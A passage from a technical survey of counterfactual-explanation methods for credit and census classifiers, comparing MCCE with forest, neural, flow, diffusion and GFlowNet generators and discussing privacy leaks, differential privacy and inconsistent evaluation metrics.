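The simplest version of NICE discloses private data because it returns the neighbour's whole record, although Brughmans and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations let companies explain decisions without disclosing such data. FACE, the What-If search and the baseline also return whole records. Redelmeier and colleagues, who introduced the baseline, call it "a very unreasonable solution" on privacy grounds.

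Even with the name removed, someone may recognise a person from the other values in their record. In a linkage attack, the attacker combines a released record with facts they already know. Suppose a bank's counterfactual is the record of a 40-year-old vet, with her postcode, 3 loans and an income of 61 thousand. A neighbour who knows the only vet of that age in the area can learn her income and how many loans she has.

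The versions of NICE that copy fewer features disclose less, but every value they copy comes from one person. MCCE usually takes its values from several people. In the 2024 paper, Redelmeier and colleagues counted how many of its counterfactuals were exact copies of training records:

| Data set | Counterfactuals | Exact copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
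| FICO | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| German Credit | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |

They conclude that this kind of breach is rare. Even at a rate of 1%, though, a lender that explained 100,000 refusals a year would disclose about 1,000 real records. The number of matches also depends heavily on the columns. In the loan example, which has only two changeable features, 52% of the rows that the trees generate match a real person, but rows with many features seldom match anyone exactly. Few people in Adult share the same census weight, so a row that matches someone on everything except that weight does not count as a copy, although it discloses almost as much.

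### Guessing who was in the data

A membership inference attack tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for example if the data come from a clinic or a debt collector. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel designed the first such attacks that use counterfactuals. The attacker requests a counterfactual for the person and measures how far away it is, then trains similar models without that person and checks whether the distance is unusual by comparison. According to *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023), an attacker with enough queries could use these attacks to reconstruct the training data.

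A bank could limit queries, but *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that needs none. The attacker collects counterfactuals that other people received and treats them as a synthetic data set. If the counterfactuals cluster around someone's record more than the general population does, that person was probably in the training data. Babaei and colleagues combined six attacks of this type, some of which also use a reference sample of 500 people from the same population.

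They attacked four methods: NICE, two versions of DiCE (one that returns real records and one that follows gradients), and Wachter's method. The table gives the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Data set | NICE | DiCE, real records | DiCE, gradients | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.694 |
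| FICO | 0.515 | 0.534 | 0.491 | 0.495 |
| Adult | 0.514 | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| ACS Income | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.505 | 0.513 |

The smallest of these data sets is COMPAS, with 6,172 people, and the largest is ACS Income, a newer counterpart of Adult, with about 200,000. Babaei and colleagues conclude that small data sets and realistic counterfactuals are the most vulnerable. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second, because its highest value comes from Wachter's method on COMPAS, where the counterfactuals never matched a training record.

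An attack AUC near 0.5 doesn't mean that a method is safe. On Adult, the attack on the version of DiCE that returns real training records scored only 0.509, probably because most of the roughly 29,000 people in the training data never appeared as anyone's counterfactual, so the attack had no information about them. Those who did appear had their full records disclosed. Babaei and colleagues also warn against treating a weak attack result as a guarantee of privacy.

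They did not test MCCE, and Redelmeier and colleagues call its vulnerability to linkage and membership attacks an open question. The results on COMPAS suggest that German Credit, with only 1,000 records, would be a good dataset to test first.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to delete every generated row that matches a training record before the search. Redelmeier and colleagues expect this to lower the other scores slightly, but the drop can be large when there are few features. In the loan example, only five of the twenty rows that the trees can generate are both valid and new. The best of these has no loans and an income of 45 thousand, so the advice would change from earning 16 thousand more to paying off all three loans. Deleting exact matches also leaves near-copies of training records in the table.

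Binning replaces exact values with ranges, so that more people share each record. The bank could report an income of "60 to 70 thousand" instead of 61. This hides the exact figure and makes the two approved 40-year-olds with 3 loans look identical, but a group of two gives little protection. Wider ranges would protect them better but may include incomes that the bank would refuse, as a range of 55 to 65 thousand already does for someone with 3 loans.

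Babaei and colleagues suggest giving everyone in a class the same typical record instead of a personal one. An attacker then sees very few different records, but the advice is no longer tailored to each applicant.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a formal guarantee. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs $S$,

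$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

This $\varepsilon$ is a privacy setting, unrelated to the plausibility threshold, and a smaller value gives more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one person's data can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11%.

MCCE as published isn't differentially private for any $\varepsilon$. In the leaf with incomes of 50, 52, 55, 61 and 64 thousand, the chance of drawing 61 is 1/5. Without that one customer it would be zero, and multiplying zero by any factor can't give 1/5. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the number of people with each possible value, including values that nobody in the leaf has. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is typically about 1, as large as the count for each income in this leaf. Larger leaves would make the noise matter less but weaken the relationships between features. The privacy losses also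 add up across the trees, because every tree uses each person's record. Nine trees with $\varepsilon = 1$ each guarantee only $\varepsilon = 9$ overall, which allows one person's record to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 8,100.

Redelmeier and colleagues say in their conclusion that differential privacy would take little effort to add, but earlier in the same paper they say that its practicality needs further work. The trees' small leaves make the earlier statement more convincing. Generation has one advantage over searching real records. Once a bank has made the trees private, it can draw any number of rows from them without further privacy loss, whereas a search of real records uses the data again for every answer. But the classifier also learned from the customers' records and still decides which rows are valid, so the bank would have to train it privately too,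 which usually makes it less accurate.

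## Other generative models as sources of candidates

Other generators can replace MCCE's trees. With the trees, the user usually has to choose the fixed features before fitting, and the trees rarely generate rows that change only a few numerical features. Some other generators avoid these two weaknesses.

### Forests trained against their own synthetic data

Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024), in *COUNTARFACTUALS*, generate candidates with an adversarial random forest. The training goes in rounds:

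1. Make a crude synthetic table by drawing each column separately from the real data, which destroys the relationships between columns.
2. Train a random forest to separate the real rows from the synthetic ones.
3. Make a better synthetic table. To draw a row, pick a leaf of the forest with a probability equal to its share of the real rows, then draw each feature separately from the real rows in that leaf.
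4. Train a new forest on the real rows and the new synthetic ones, and repeat until a forest does no better than guessing.

When the last forest cannot tell synthetic rows from real ones, the features within each leaf must be roughly independent, since a tree could otherwise use their relationship to separate the two.

In the earlier example of ten approved 40-year-olds, the crude table contains rows such as (0, 64) and (3, 31), which pair no loans with a high income or three loans with a low one. A tree that splits at 1.5 loans and at an income of 49.5 thousand puts five of the real people in a leaf with at most one loan and a low income, and the other five in a leaf with at least two loans and a high income. The other two leaves hold only synthetic rows, so they get a weight of zero. Drawing loans and income separately within the two remaining leaves gives the same twenty rows, with the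 same probabilities, as MCCE's trees.

The forest also gives a probability density for any record, which MCCE doesn't compute:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{l \in L(x)} w_l \; h_{l1}(x_1)\, h_{l2}(x_2) \cdots h_{lp}(x_p)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the set of leaves that the record falls into, one per tree, $w_l$ is the weight of leaf $l$, and $h_{lj}$ is the distribution of feature $j$ among the real rows in that leaf. If we treat income as discrete, the record (3, 61) has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. The method actually fits a continuous distribution to each numerical feature in each leaf, so it can return an income that isn't in the data, whereas MCCE only copies recorded values.

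### Holding any feature at the person's value

Dandl and colleagues add the classifier's prediction as a column before training the forest, much as MCCE does. They can then sample rows with the desired decision and with any set of features held at the person's values. To do so, they change the weights of the leaves. If $C$ is the set of held features and $c_j$ the value of feature $j$, the new weight is

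$$w'_l = \frac{w_l \prod_{j \in C} h_{lj}(c_j)}{\sum_m w_m \prod_{j \in C} h_{mj}(c_j)}$$

Suppose the applicant can't change their income of 45 thousand. Only the leaf with low incomes contains that value, so its weight becomes 1. The forest then draws no loans with probability 0.4 and one loan with probability 0.6, and the bank would approve both records. If the applicant instead can't pay off any of their 3 loans, the candidates come from the other leaf, the only one with people who have 3 loans. It supplies incomes of 50, 52, 55, 61 and 64 thousand, and the bank would approve the last two. The same forest handles both cases, whereas MCCE's chain, which generates loans before income, easily handles only the second.

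Each of these rows changes a single feature. MCCE would almost never draw such a row on FICO, but a generator that holds 21 of the 22 changeable features fixed produces only such rows. However, the held values may be a rare combination, and if no leaf fits all of them, every weight is zero and that choice of features yields no candidates.

### Two ways of using the forest

Dandl and colleagues build two algorithms on this sampler. One uses it inside MOC, the evolutionary method that returned 82 records for one German credit customer. MOC starts from a population of records close to the person. In each generation, it recombines good records in pairs, mutates some of their values, and ranks parents and offspring together on four scores: the gap between the prediction and the desired range, the Gower distance, the share of changed features, and the distance to the nearest real records. The top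 rank goes to records that no other record dominates, meaning that none is at least as good on every score and better on one. Within a rank, records that differ most from the rest come first. MOC stops after a set number of generations or when the scores no longer improve, and returns the Pareto set.

By default, MOC mutates each feature independently, so it can change a person's occupation from cleaner to doctor without changing their education. An existing variant draws the new values from conditional trees, while Dandl and colleagues draw them from the adversarial forest. They also replace the distance to the nearest real records with $e^{-\hat p(x)}$, which falls as the density rises, and return only valid records.

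The old plausibility score uses a single neighbour by default, so a record next to one outlier scores as well as a record surrounded by many others. A density score avoids this, but the forest treats features as independent within a leaf. In the loan example, the density score therefore gives (3, 50) the same probability as (3, 61), although only the second describes a real person. The distance to the nearest approved record distinguishes them, since it is 0.037 for the first and 0 for the second.

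The other algorithm uses only the forest. It first measures how much each feature matters for this person by varying that feature while keeping the others fixed, and taking the standard deviation of the predictions. For the applicant, six evenly spaced incomes across the range of 100 thousand give scores that span 100 points, and six loan counts from 0 to 5 give scores that span 50. Income therefore matters twice as much as loans, and age doesn't matter.

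The algorithm then picks a few features to change, with probabilities proportional to their importance, and draws rows from the forest with the other features held fixed. If it may change only one feature, it picks income two-thirds of the time and never picks age. It repeats this many times with different features, pools the rows, discards those that the classifier rejects and returns the Pareto set. It still searches the sampled rows, but most of them already change few features.

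The published pseudocode contradicts this description. It draws the same small number of features but holds them fixed and changes all the others. The experiment limited this number to $\min(\lceil \sqrt{p} + 3 \rceil, p)$, which is 8 for a record with 20 features. For such a record, the method changes at most 8 features according to the text but at least 12 according to the pseudocode. Dandl and colleagues describe the limit as the largest number of features that may change, so an implementation should follow the text.

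### A test on data with known densities

The true density of real data is unknown, so Dandl and colleagues tested their methods on six synthetic data sets. Three have two features, and the others come from randomly generated networks of dependent variables with 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. For each data set, they fitted an XGBoost classifier to 5,000 rows, gave the counterfactual methods another 5,000 rows, and explained ten records. They compared the two forest algorithms with MOC, the MOC variant with conditional trees, and the version of NICE optimized for plausibility. Every method except NICE generated 1,000 candidates per record, which is also MCCE's usual K.

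On average, the forest algorithms found more plausible counterfactuals than the other methods. The standalone version was also the fastest, and its speed advantage grew with the number of features. It did worse on one of the two-dimensional data sets, where its counterfactuals were farther from the original records and changed more features. The comparison did not include MCCE.

Dandl and colleagues also ranked the counterfactuals by each plausibility score and by the true density. The median correlation with the true-density ranking was 0.84 for the forest's density score and 0.69 for the distance to the nearest records (p ≈ 0.000007 for the difference). But the test defines plausibility as density, which is the quantity the forest estimates, so the result provides little evidence about whether people would find the records realistic. The test also covers only 60 records, with at most 20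 dimensions and plenty of data.

Dandl and colleagues' example with real data shows that a plausible counterfactual may not be usable advice. A random forest rated a batch of Taiwanese coffee, grown at 800 metres, as bad. One counterfactual changed the country to Colombia, the variety from Typica to Caturra and the altitude to about 1,736 metres. These changes fit together, since Caturra was the most common Colombian variety in the data. But a Taiwanese grower can't move the farm to Colombia or change the harvest year from 2014 to 2013, as this counterfactual would also require. Another counterfactual only raised the altitude to 953 metres. Dandl and colleagues say that plausible counterfactuals are not recommendations for action, because such recommendations would require knowledge of cause and effect.

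### Early neural generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a detector in a similar way, with neural networks in place of forests. The generator turns random noise into records, and a discriminator learns to separate them from real ones. Yang, Alva and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Counterfactual Synthesizer for Interpretation*, give both networks the person's record $q$ as an extra input and add a counterfactual loss to the generator's training:

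$$L^{cf} = L^{ce}\big(f(G(z \mid q)),\, y'\big) + l\big(G(z \mid q),\, q\big)$$

Here $G(z \mid q)$ is the record generated from the noise $z$, $L^{ce}$ penalises predictions that differ from the desired decision $y'$, and $l$ is a distance. This is Wachter's objective, but training the network minimises it once over many people instead of separately for each person.

The basic version of Yang and colleagues' generator worked poorly for rare values. On the Adult dataset, it reproduced the data well for married people but failed for widowed people, because the training data contained too few of them. To fix this, they used umbrella sampling, a technique from computational physics. It draws several samples, each biased towards a different part of the range, and then reweights them to recover the original proportions. They also built assumed causal relationships between features into the generator's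 structure.

*Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach. Its generator receives the person's record, the current prediction and the target prediction, and returns a counterfactual in a single pass. It is trained to produce counterfactuals that reach the target, stay close to the original record and resemble real data. Both methods penalize changes but don't prevent them, so the generator may alter a fixed feature or return an invalid record.

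Other methods from this period still search, but inside a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns codes back into records. According to *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025), REVISE follows the classifier's gradient through the space of codes, decodes the result and measures the distance between records. CLUE works similarly but uses Bayesian neural networks, which estimate how uncertain their predictions are. C-CHVAE conditions the VAE on the fixed features, then tries random codes at growing distances from the person's own until one decodes to a valid record. This needs no gradients but many calls to the classifier (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, *FlowCF*, 2026).

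Codes near those of real people are meant to decode to realistic records, but the decoder can produce values outside a feature's range. On the Adult dataset, for example, CLUE returned an 11-year-old.

### Learning from pairs of refused and approved people

Newer generators often learn from example counterfactuals. No data set of true counterfactuals exists, so *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) constructs one. For each training record, it uses the $K$ nearest neighbours among the records that the classifier puts in the other class as the counterfactuals. The generator therefore learns to imitate a search of real records.

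DiCoFlex learns the distribution of these neighbours with a normalizing flow, an invertible function that turns records into simple random noise. Running it backwards turns noise into records. Because the function is invertible, the model can compute the density of any record exactly:

$$p_\theta(x' \mid x, y') = p_Z\big(f_\theta(x'; x, y')\big) \cdot \left|\det J_{f_\theta}(x'; x, y')\right|$$

Here $x$ is the person's record, $y'$ is the desired class, $p_Z$ is the density of the noise, and the determinant accounts for how much the function stretches or shrinks space around $x'$. Training maximises the density of the chosen neighbours.

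The user can control how many features change by setting a power $p$, which the network takes as an input. During training, the neighbours are chosen by a distance that raises each feature's change to the power $p$ and adds up the results. At $p = 2$ and $K = 3$, with each feature scaled by its range, the applicant's nearest approved neighbours are (3, 61), (3, 64) and (2, 50). At $p = 0.01$, every change counts as almost 1 whatever its size, so (1, 45) replaces (2, 50) and all three neighbours change one feature. The user can therefore get records like these by setting $p$ to 0.01, without retraining the network.

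Lowering $p$ works less consistently on real data. On the Adult dataset, when $p$ went from 2 to 0.01, the share of numerical features that moved by more than 5% of their range fell from 50% to 35%, but the share of categorical features that changed rose from 52% to 57%.

To keep a feature fixed, DiCoFlex multiplies changes in it by a large penalty when choosing the neighbours, and the network also receives the list of fixed features as input. The feature can still change. Suppose the applicant's income is fixed at 45 thousand. Only one approved 40-year-old earns exactly that, so the other two neighbours have incomes of 42 and 49 thousand, and the flow learns to make similar changes. In a test on Adult, 4.5% of the counterfactuals changed the person's sex when it was supposed to stay fixed, compared with 20% when it was free to change. In a similar test for age, 6.9% changed age by more than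 5% of its range.

Furman and colleagues report a validity of 1.000 for DiCoFlex on all five of their data sets, but for each person they generated up to 100 records and picked ten at random from the valid ones. DiCoFlex therefore needs to run the classifier on its candidates, as MCCE does, even though the flow trains only on the classifier's decisions.

Panagiotou and Ntoutsi's FlowCF also pairs each record with its nearest neighbours in the desired class, but it uses flow matching to learn how to move the record towards them. During training, the network receives points on the straight line between a record and a neighbour and predicts the displacement from the record to the neighbour. For a categorical feature, it predicts the neighbour's category, since there is no halfway point between renting and owning. To explain a decision, FlowCF takes one step from the person's own record.

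Training minimises squared error, so this step tends towards the average of the neighbours. Ignoring the other loss terms, the applicant would move to the average of (3, 61), (3, 64) and (2, 50), which is 2.67 loans and an income of 58.3 thousand. The bank would approve that record, with a score of 31.7, but the record is impossible because the number of loans must be whole.

FlowCF then trains a second network, the gate, which decides which of these changes to apply. If $F(x)$ is the moved record and $g$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, the counterfactual is

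$$x' = (1 - g) \odot x + g \odot F(x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. The loss charges for every open gate, so the gate network closes as many as it can while the record stays valid. When it explains a decision, FlowCF rounds each gate to 0 or 1, and a closed gate leaves the feature exactly as it was. Fixing a feature just means closing its gate.

In the loan example, closing the gate for loans gives 3 loans and an income of 58.3 thousand, which scores 28.3, so the bank refuses. To handle such cases, the last stage of training freezes the gates and adjusts the displacements, which could move the income past 60 thousand. It also shortens the remaining displacements where the decision allows it.

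FlowCF fits a substitute network to the classifier's decisions on the training data and uses that network's gradients, so it doesn't call the classifier when it explains a decision. It therefore can't guarantee that its counterfactuals are valid. On average, 93.9% were valid across six data sets, but only 84.1% were valid on a credit default data set, where about one person in six would get advice that doesn't work. The lender wouldn't notice unless it ran the classifier once on each counterfactual. Running FlowCF again would give the same counterfactual, because it uses no random noise when it explains a decision.

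Panagiotou and Ntoutsi emphasise that FlowCF changes only 29% of the numerical features, while the best of the six other methods changes 89%. FlowCF changes categorical features more freely. On Adult, it changes about one of the four numerical features and about four of the eight categorical ones, so about five in total, while DiCE changes about three.

### Steering the generator with the classifier

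Diffusion models learn to undo noise. Training adds noise to real records over many small steps, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To generate a record, one starts from noise and applies the reverse steps in order. Zhang and colleagues start instead from a noisy version of the person's record and steer each reverse step towards the desired decision. For numerical features, the unguided step draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The guided step draws from

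$$\mathcal{N}(\mu + \Sigma g,\; \Sigma)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log probability that the classifier assigns to the desired class. Zhang and colleagues also subtract the gradient of the distance to the person's record, which keeps the result close to the person.

A category has no gradient, because one can't move a small distance from renting to owning. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each category with a list of shares that add up to 1, using the Gumbel-softmax formula:

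$$\tilde x_i = \frac{\exp\big((g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((g_j + \log \pi_j)/\tau\big)}$$

In this formula, $\pi_i$ is the probability of category $i$, $g_i$ is random noise (not a gradient), and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose the sums $g_i + \log \pi_i$ for renting, owning and living rent-free are 1, 0 and −1. At $\tau = 1$, the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\tau = 0.1$, renting gets more than 0.9999. A low temperature blocks the gradient, but raising the temperature makes the shares a worse approximation of a single category. In a test on loan data, a temperature of 0.3 matched the real distribution of categories best.

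This method holds features fixed by overwriting them at every step with a noisy copy of the person's values, and at the end with the values themselves. This lets the other features adapt to the fixed ones. Validity still falls when features are fixed, from 94% on Adult with every feature free to 86% with one fixed. Steering requires a differentiable classifier, so the method can't explain a random forest.

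*PAR* (Sabu, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) trains two probabilistic circuits, one on accepted people and one on refused people. A probabilistic circuit builds a joint distribution from sums and products of one-variable distributions, so its probabilities are exact and quick to compute. The adversarial forest's density, a weighted sum of products, has the same form. A neural network then learns to propose records that the classifier accepts, that are likely among accepted people and unlikely among refused ones, and that change few features. The method uses the classifier's gradient only during training.

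The network receives the person's fixed features, the likelihood of their record among accepted people, and a summary of the nearest accepted records. Two refused 40-year-olds can therefore get different proposals, whereas MCCE draws their candidates from the same distribution.

A proposal can be invalid or change too much, so a short search follows. If the proposal is valid, PAR removes needless changes one by one. Otherwise, it tries changing single features without exceeding the number of changes in the proposal. This search contributes a lot:

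| Data set | Valid before search | Valid after search | Features changed before | Features changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 93.6% | 98.5% | 4.75 | 3.26 |
| German Credit | 95.4% | 100% | 6.92 | 3.59 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 85.7% | 99.2% | 4.65 | 2.22 |

The search raises the time per person from 0.1 or 0.2 seconds to slightly more than one second.

Sabu and colleagues also trained the network without the part of the loss that involves the classifier, so only the two circuits pulled proposals towards accepted people. Before any search, 87% of the counterfactuals on Adult were still valid, but only 5% on German Credit and 18% on Give Me Some Credit were, so resembling accepted people was often not enough for a proposal to be accepted.

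PAR always leaves the fixed features unchanged, and it can enforce rules such as "if education rises, age must rise too". Changing which features are fixed requires a new network, although the bank can train it on samples from the circuits instead of the original data. PAR also divides every numeric feature into ranges. The classifier in the experiments took these ranges as input, so the results don't apply directly to a classifier that uses exact incomes.

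### Building a counterfactual one change at a time

*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) builds a counterfactual through a series of edits. It starts from the person's record and repeatedly picks a feature and a new value for it, until it picks the option to stop. It can change each feature at most once. A neural network supplies the probabilities for these choices, and training adjusts them until the chance of ending at a record is proportional to that record's reward.

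The reward is the product of four factors (validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity), each raised to a power that sets its weight. The sparsity factor is $e^{-(n-1)}$ for $n$ changed features, so it is 1 for one change and 0.37 for two.

For example, if incomes from 10 to 110 thousand are divided into ten ranges, each represented by its midpoint, and the number of loans can be 0 to 5, the bank would approve 33 of the 60 possible records. Seven of these change one of the applicant's features and 26 change two. If the reward is zero for a refused record and otherwise equals the sparsity factor, the rewards add up to 7 + 26 × 0.37 = 16.6. Each record with one change then has a probability of 6.0% and each record with two changes has 2.2%, but the method still proposes two changes 58% of the time because there are more such records. A larger weight on sparsity would lower this share. Furman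 and colleagues also use a reward temperature of 40, which probably concentrates the draws on the best records much more than in this example.

The training method, a generative flow network or GFlowNet, doesn't need to list all the records. It enforces this equation for every sequence of edits:

$$F(x_0) \prod_t P_F(a_t \mid s_t) = R(x') \prod_t P_B(a_t \mid s_{t+1})$$

$P_F$ is the probability of each edit $a_t$ given the current record $s_t$, and $R(x')$ is the reward of the final record. $P_B$ is the probability of undoing an edit, which the method sets equal for all edits made so far. $F(x_0)$ is a learned total, 16.6 in the example. The record with 1 loan and an income of 55 thousand can be reached by changing either the loans or the income first, and the equation gives each order half of the record's 2.2% probability. Training minimises the squared difference between the logarithms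 of the two sides of the equation.

The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so the method works with any classifier that gives a probability. It keeps a feature fixed by setting the probability of picking it to zero, and it can also forbid a change in one direction, such as a fall in age. These rules can change without retraining. On Adult, Furman and colleagues compared this with retraining under the same rules. With the strictest set, which fixed sex, race, native country and marital status and allowed age and education only to rise, 97% of the counterfactuals were valid without retraining and 99% with it.

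This method also searches briefly, drawing several records per person (ten in the experiments), discarding the invalid ones and ranking the rest by reward. The filter is necessary because the validity factor can be nonzero for refused records, so a record that the classifier narrowly refuses can still receive a substantial reward. Such rewards help the network learn in which direction to move.

CounterFlowNet divides each numerical feature into ranges, 64 in the experiments with numerical data, and returns the midpoint of a range so that the choices are finite. This can distort the person's own record. In an Adult example from Furman and colleagues, the original record has a capital gain of 781 dollars and a capital loss of 34 dollars. These are the midpoints of the lowest ranges, so the person probably had neither a gain nor a loss.

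Some of their examples are also odd. One counterfactual gives this person, a man, the relationship category "Wife". In an example from Give Me Some Credit, a borrower moves from high risk to low risk while the number of payments 60 to 89 days late rises from 0 to 3. Plausibility is only one factor in the reward, so an implausible record that scores well on the others can still be chosen.

### Speed, control and guarantees

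These generators are much faster than optimisation. DiCoFlex took 0.12 seconds to produce one counterfactual for each of 100 people, while DiCE, REVISE and another gradient method took more than 1,000 seconds. The advantage over MCCE is much smaller. On Adult, MCCE needs about 4 seconds to fit its trees and then about 12 milliseconds per person, compared with about 1 millisecond for DiCoFlex and 5 for the diffusion model. The timings come from different computers, but a bank that explains one decision at a time wouldn't notice a difference of about 10 milliseconds.

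Training time varies more. FlowCF takes under 35 seconds on a graphics card to train and produce explanations for 1,000 people, but CounterFlowNet takes up to 10 hours to train on each data set. A bank that often retrains its classifier would have to repeat this training each time.

Being able to choose at query time which features stay fixed is a more substantial gain. With the adversarial forest or CounterFlowNet, an applicant can name any features they cannot change, not only those early in a chain, and get new candidates from the same model. The diffusion model also accepts any set of fixed features, whereas DiCoFlex supports only the sets it was trained on and may still change the features in them.

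Neither the generators nor MCCE's trees guarantee a valid record on their own. MCCE, the forest algorithms and CounterFlowNet return only records that have passed the classifier, so when they fail, they return no record. FlowCF and the diffusion model always return a record, but some of these are invalid. Checking their output would take one call to the classifier per person.

| Method | Generator | Categorical features | Fixed features guaranteed | Access to the classifier |
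|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCCE | Chain of decision trees | Yes | Yes, chosen before fitting | Decisions |
| Adversarial forest, alone or in MOC | Random forest trained against its own synthetic rows | Yes | Yes, chosen per person | Scores |
| GAN of Yang and colleagues | Conditional GAN | Yes | No, only a distance penalty | Gradients in training |
| GAN of Van Looveren and colleagues | Conditional GAN | Yes | No, only a distance penalty | Gradients in training |
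| REVISE, CLUE | VAE with gradient search | Two values only, in CARLA | No | Gradients for each person |
| C-CHVAE | Conditional VAE with random search | Two values only, in CARLA | Yes, as conditions of the VAE | Decisions, many per person |
| DiCoFlex | Normalizing flow | Yes, as 0/1 columns | No, only a penalty | Decisions |
| Tabular diffusion | Diffusion model | Yes | Yes, chosen per person | Gradients for each person |
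| CounterFlowNet | GFlowNet | Yes, with numbers in ranges | Yes, chosen per person | Scores |
| PAR | Neural network guided by probabilistic circuits | Yes, with numbers in ranges | Yes, chosen before training | Gradients in training, decisions for each person |
| FlowCF | Flow matching with a gate | Yes | Yes, by closing the gate | Decisions in training, none afterwards |

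## Scoring the size of the change, validity, constraint violations and run time

A bank choosing between MCCE and the other generators would need to read how each paper defines its scores before comparing them. Two papers may use the same name for different quantities, and a poor method can do well on any single score.

### Counting the changes

Redelmeier and colleagues define L0 as the number of features that change, while Pawelczyk and colleagues divide that number by the total number of features. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compute that share separately for numerical and categorical features. Furman and colleagues use two definitions in the CounterFlowNet paper. When every feature is grouped into ranges, they report the share of features that stay the same, so higher is better. When the data contain exact numbers, they count a numerical feature as changed only if it moves by more than 5% of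 its range.

Suppose the applicant is 40, with 3 loans and an income of 45 thousand, and receives the counterfactual with 2 loans and an income of 50 thousand. As before, the range is 5 for loans and 100 thousand for income.

| Score | Value | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 2 | Lower |
| Share of features changed | 0.67 | Lower |
| Share of features unchanged | 0.33 | Higher |
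| Share of features moved by more than 5% of their range | 0.33 | Lower |

The last value is 0.33 because the income changes by exactly 5% of its range, which doesn't count as a change. Two papers could both report "sparsity 0.33" for this record, and in one of them it would be a poor result.

MCCE's own scores can cause this confusion. In the CounterFlowNet paper, MCCE has a sparsity of 24.93% on Adult, which is the share of features left unchanged, so it changed 75% of them. In the 2024 MCCE paper, it changes 2.70 of 13 features, or 21%. The gap probably comes from how Furman and colleagues ran MCCE for the CounterFlowNet paper. Only 31% of its records were valid in their test, although MCCE's last step discards every invalid row, so they may have scored rows taken straight from the trees.

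An exact count of changed features also treats small and large changes alike, so moving from 44 to 45 working hours a week counts as much as getting married. This matters most for neural generators, whose decoders seldom reproduce a number exactly. On FICO, REVISE changed an average of 21.71 of the 22 changeable features and MCCE changed 12.67, but REVISE's changes were smaller in total (1.64 against 1.95).

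The 5% threshold removes this problem but creates another for skewed features. Capital gains in Adult go up to 99,999 dollars, so a difference of less than 5,000 dollars doesn't count as a change. In the 2021 preprint, Redelmeier and colleagues show a counterfactual from CEM, a gradient method, that reverses the decision by raising one person's capital gain from 2,174 to 5,945 dollars and changing nothing else. That rise is only 3.8% of the range, so under the threshold this counterfactual would have no changed features.

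### Adding up the changes

The choice of scale can reverse a ranking by L1 distance. One counterfactual for the applicant has 3 loans and an income of 62 thousand, and another has 1 loan and an income of 45 thousand. Dividing each change by the feature's range gives 0.17 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so the raise is the smaller change. If most customers earned similar amounts, the standard deviation might be 10 thousand for income and 1.5 for loans. Dividing by the standard deviations would then give 1.7 and 1.33, so paying off two loans would be the smaller change.

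Papers also differ in whether they add the changes or average them. Redelmeier and colleagues define L1 as the Gower distance, which is an average over all features and can't exceed 1. But in the 2024 paper, Redelmeier and colleagues print values as high as 13.4, for CLUE on German Credit. The tables show what they must have computed. CLUE changed every feature on every data set, and each change of category adds 1 before averaging, which allows a simple check:

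| Data set | Categorical features | Printed L1 for CLUE | Remainder for the numerical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7 | 7.83 | 0.83 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| FICO | 2 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| German Credit | 13 | 13.4 | 0.4 |

The printed values are consistent with a sum of the scaled changes, not divided by the number of features. The mix-up goes back at least to the preprint, where a footnote equates the L1 norm, which is a sum, with the Gower distance.

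Not dividing L1 by the number of features doesn't affect rankings within a data set, because every method has the same number of features, but it does affect comparisons between data sets. MCCE's L1 is 1.90 on German Credit and 1.95 on FICO. Dividing by their 20 and 23 features gives 0.095 and 0.085, so the average change per feature is smaller on FICO. MCCE's L1 averages 0.56 on Adult. Since L1 is a sum and each change of category adds 1 to it, at least 44% of MCCE's counterfactuals there leave every category unchanged.

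CLUE's L1 is probably too high. The 2024 paper shows one of CLUE's counterfactuals for Adult, and six of its seven categories match the original record, although the L0 of 13 means that all seven changed. Most likely, CLUE's decoder returns values such as 0.02 instead of 0. These are rounded in the printed record, but the score counts each one as a full change of category. In the preprint, CLUE had an L0 of only 7.43 and an L1 of 2.24 on the same data.

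Even a shared definition doesn't make figures from two papers comparable. Furman and colleagues report a distance of 0.44 for DiCE on the numerical features of Adult, and Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report 2.643. The first distance is a sum and the second an average, so the second should be smaller. But Furman and colleagues ran the version of DiCE that returns real records, while Panagiotou and Ntoutsi ran the gradient version, and this difference seems to matter far more than the formula.

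### Validity, success rate and coverage

Let $n$ be the number of people to explain, $r$ the number who received a counterfactual and $v$ the number who received a valid one. Then

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{v}{r}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{r}{n}, \qquad \frac{v}{n} = \text{success rate} \times \text{coverage}$$

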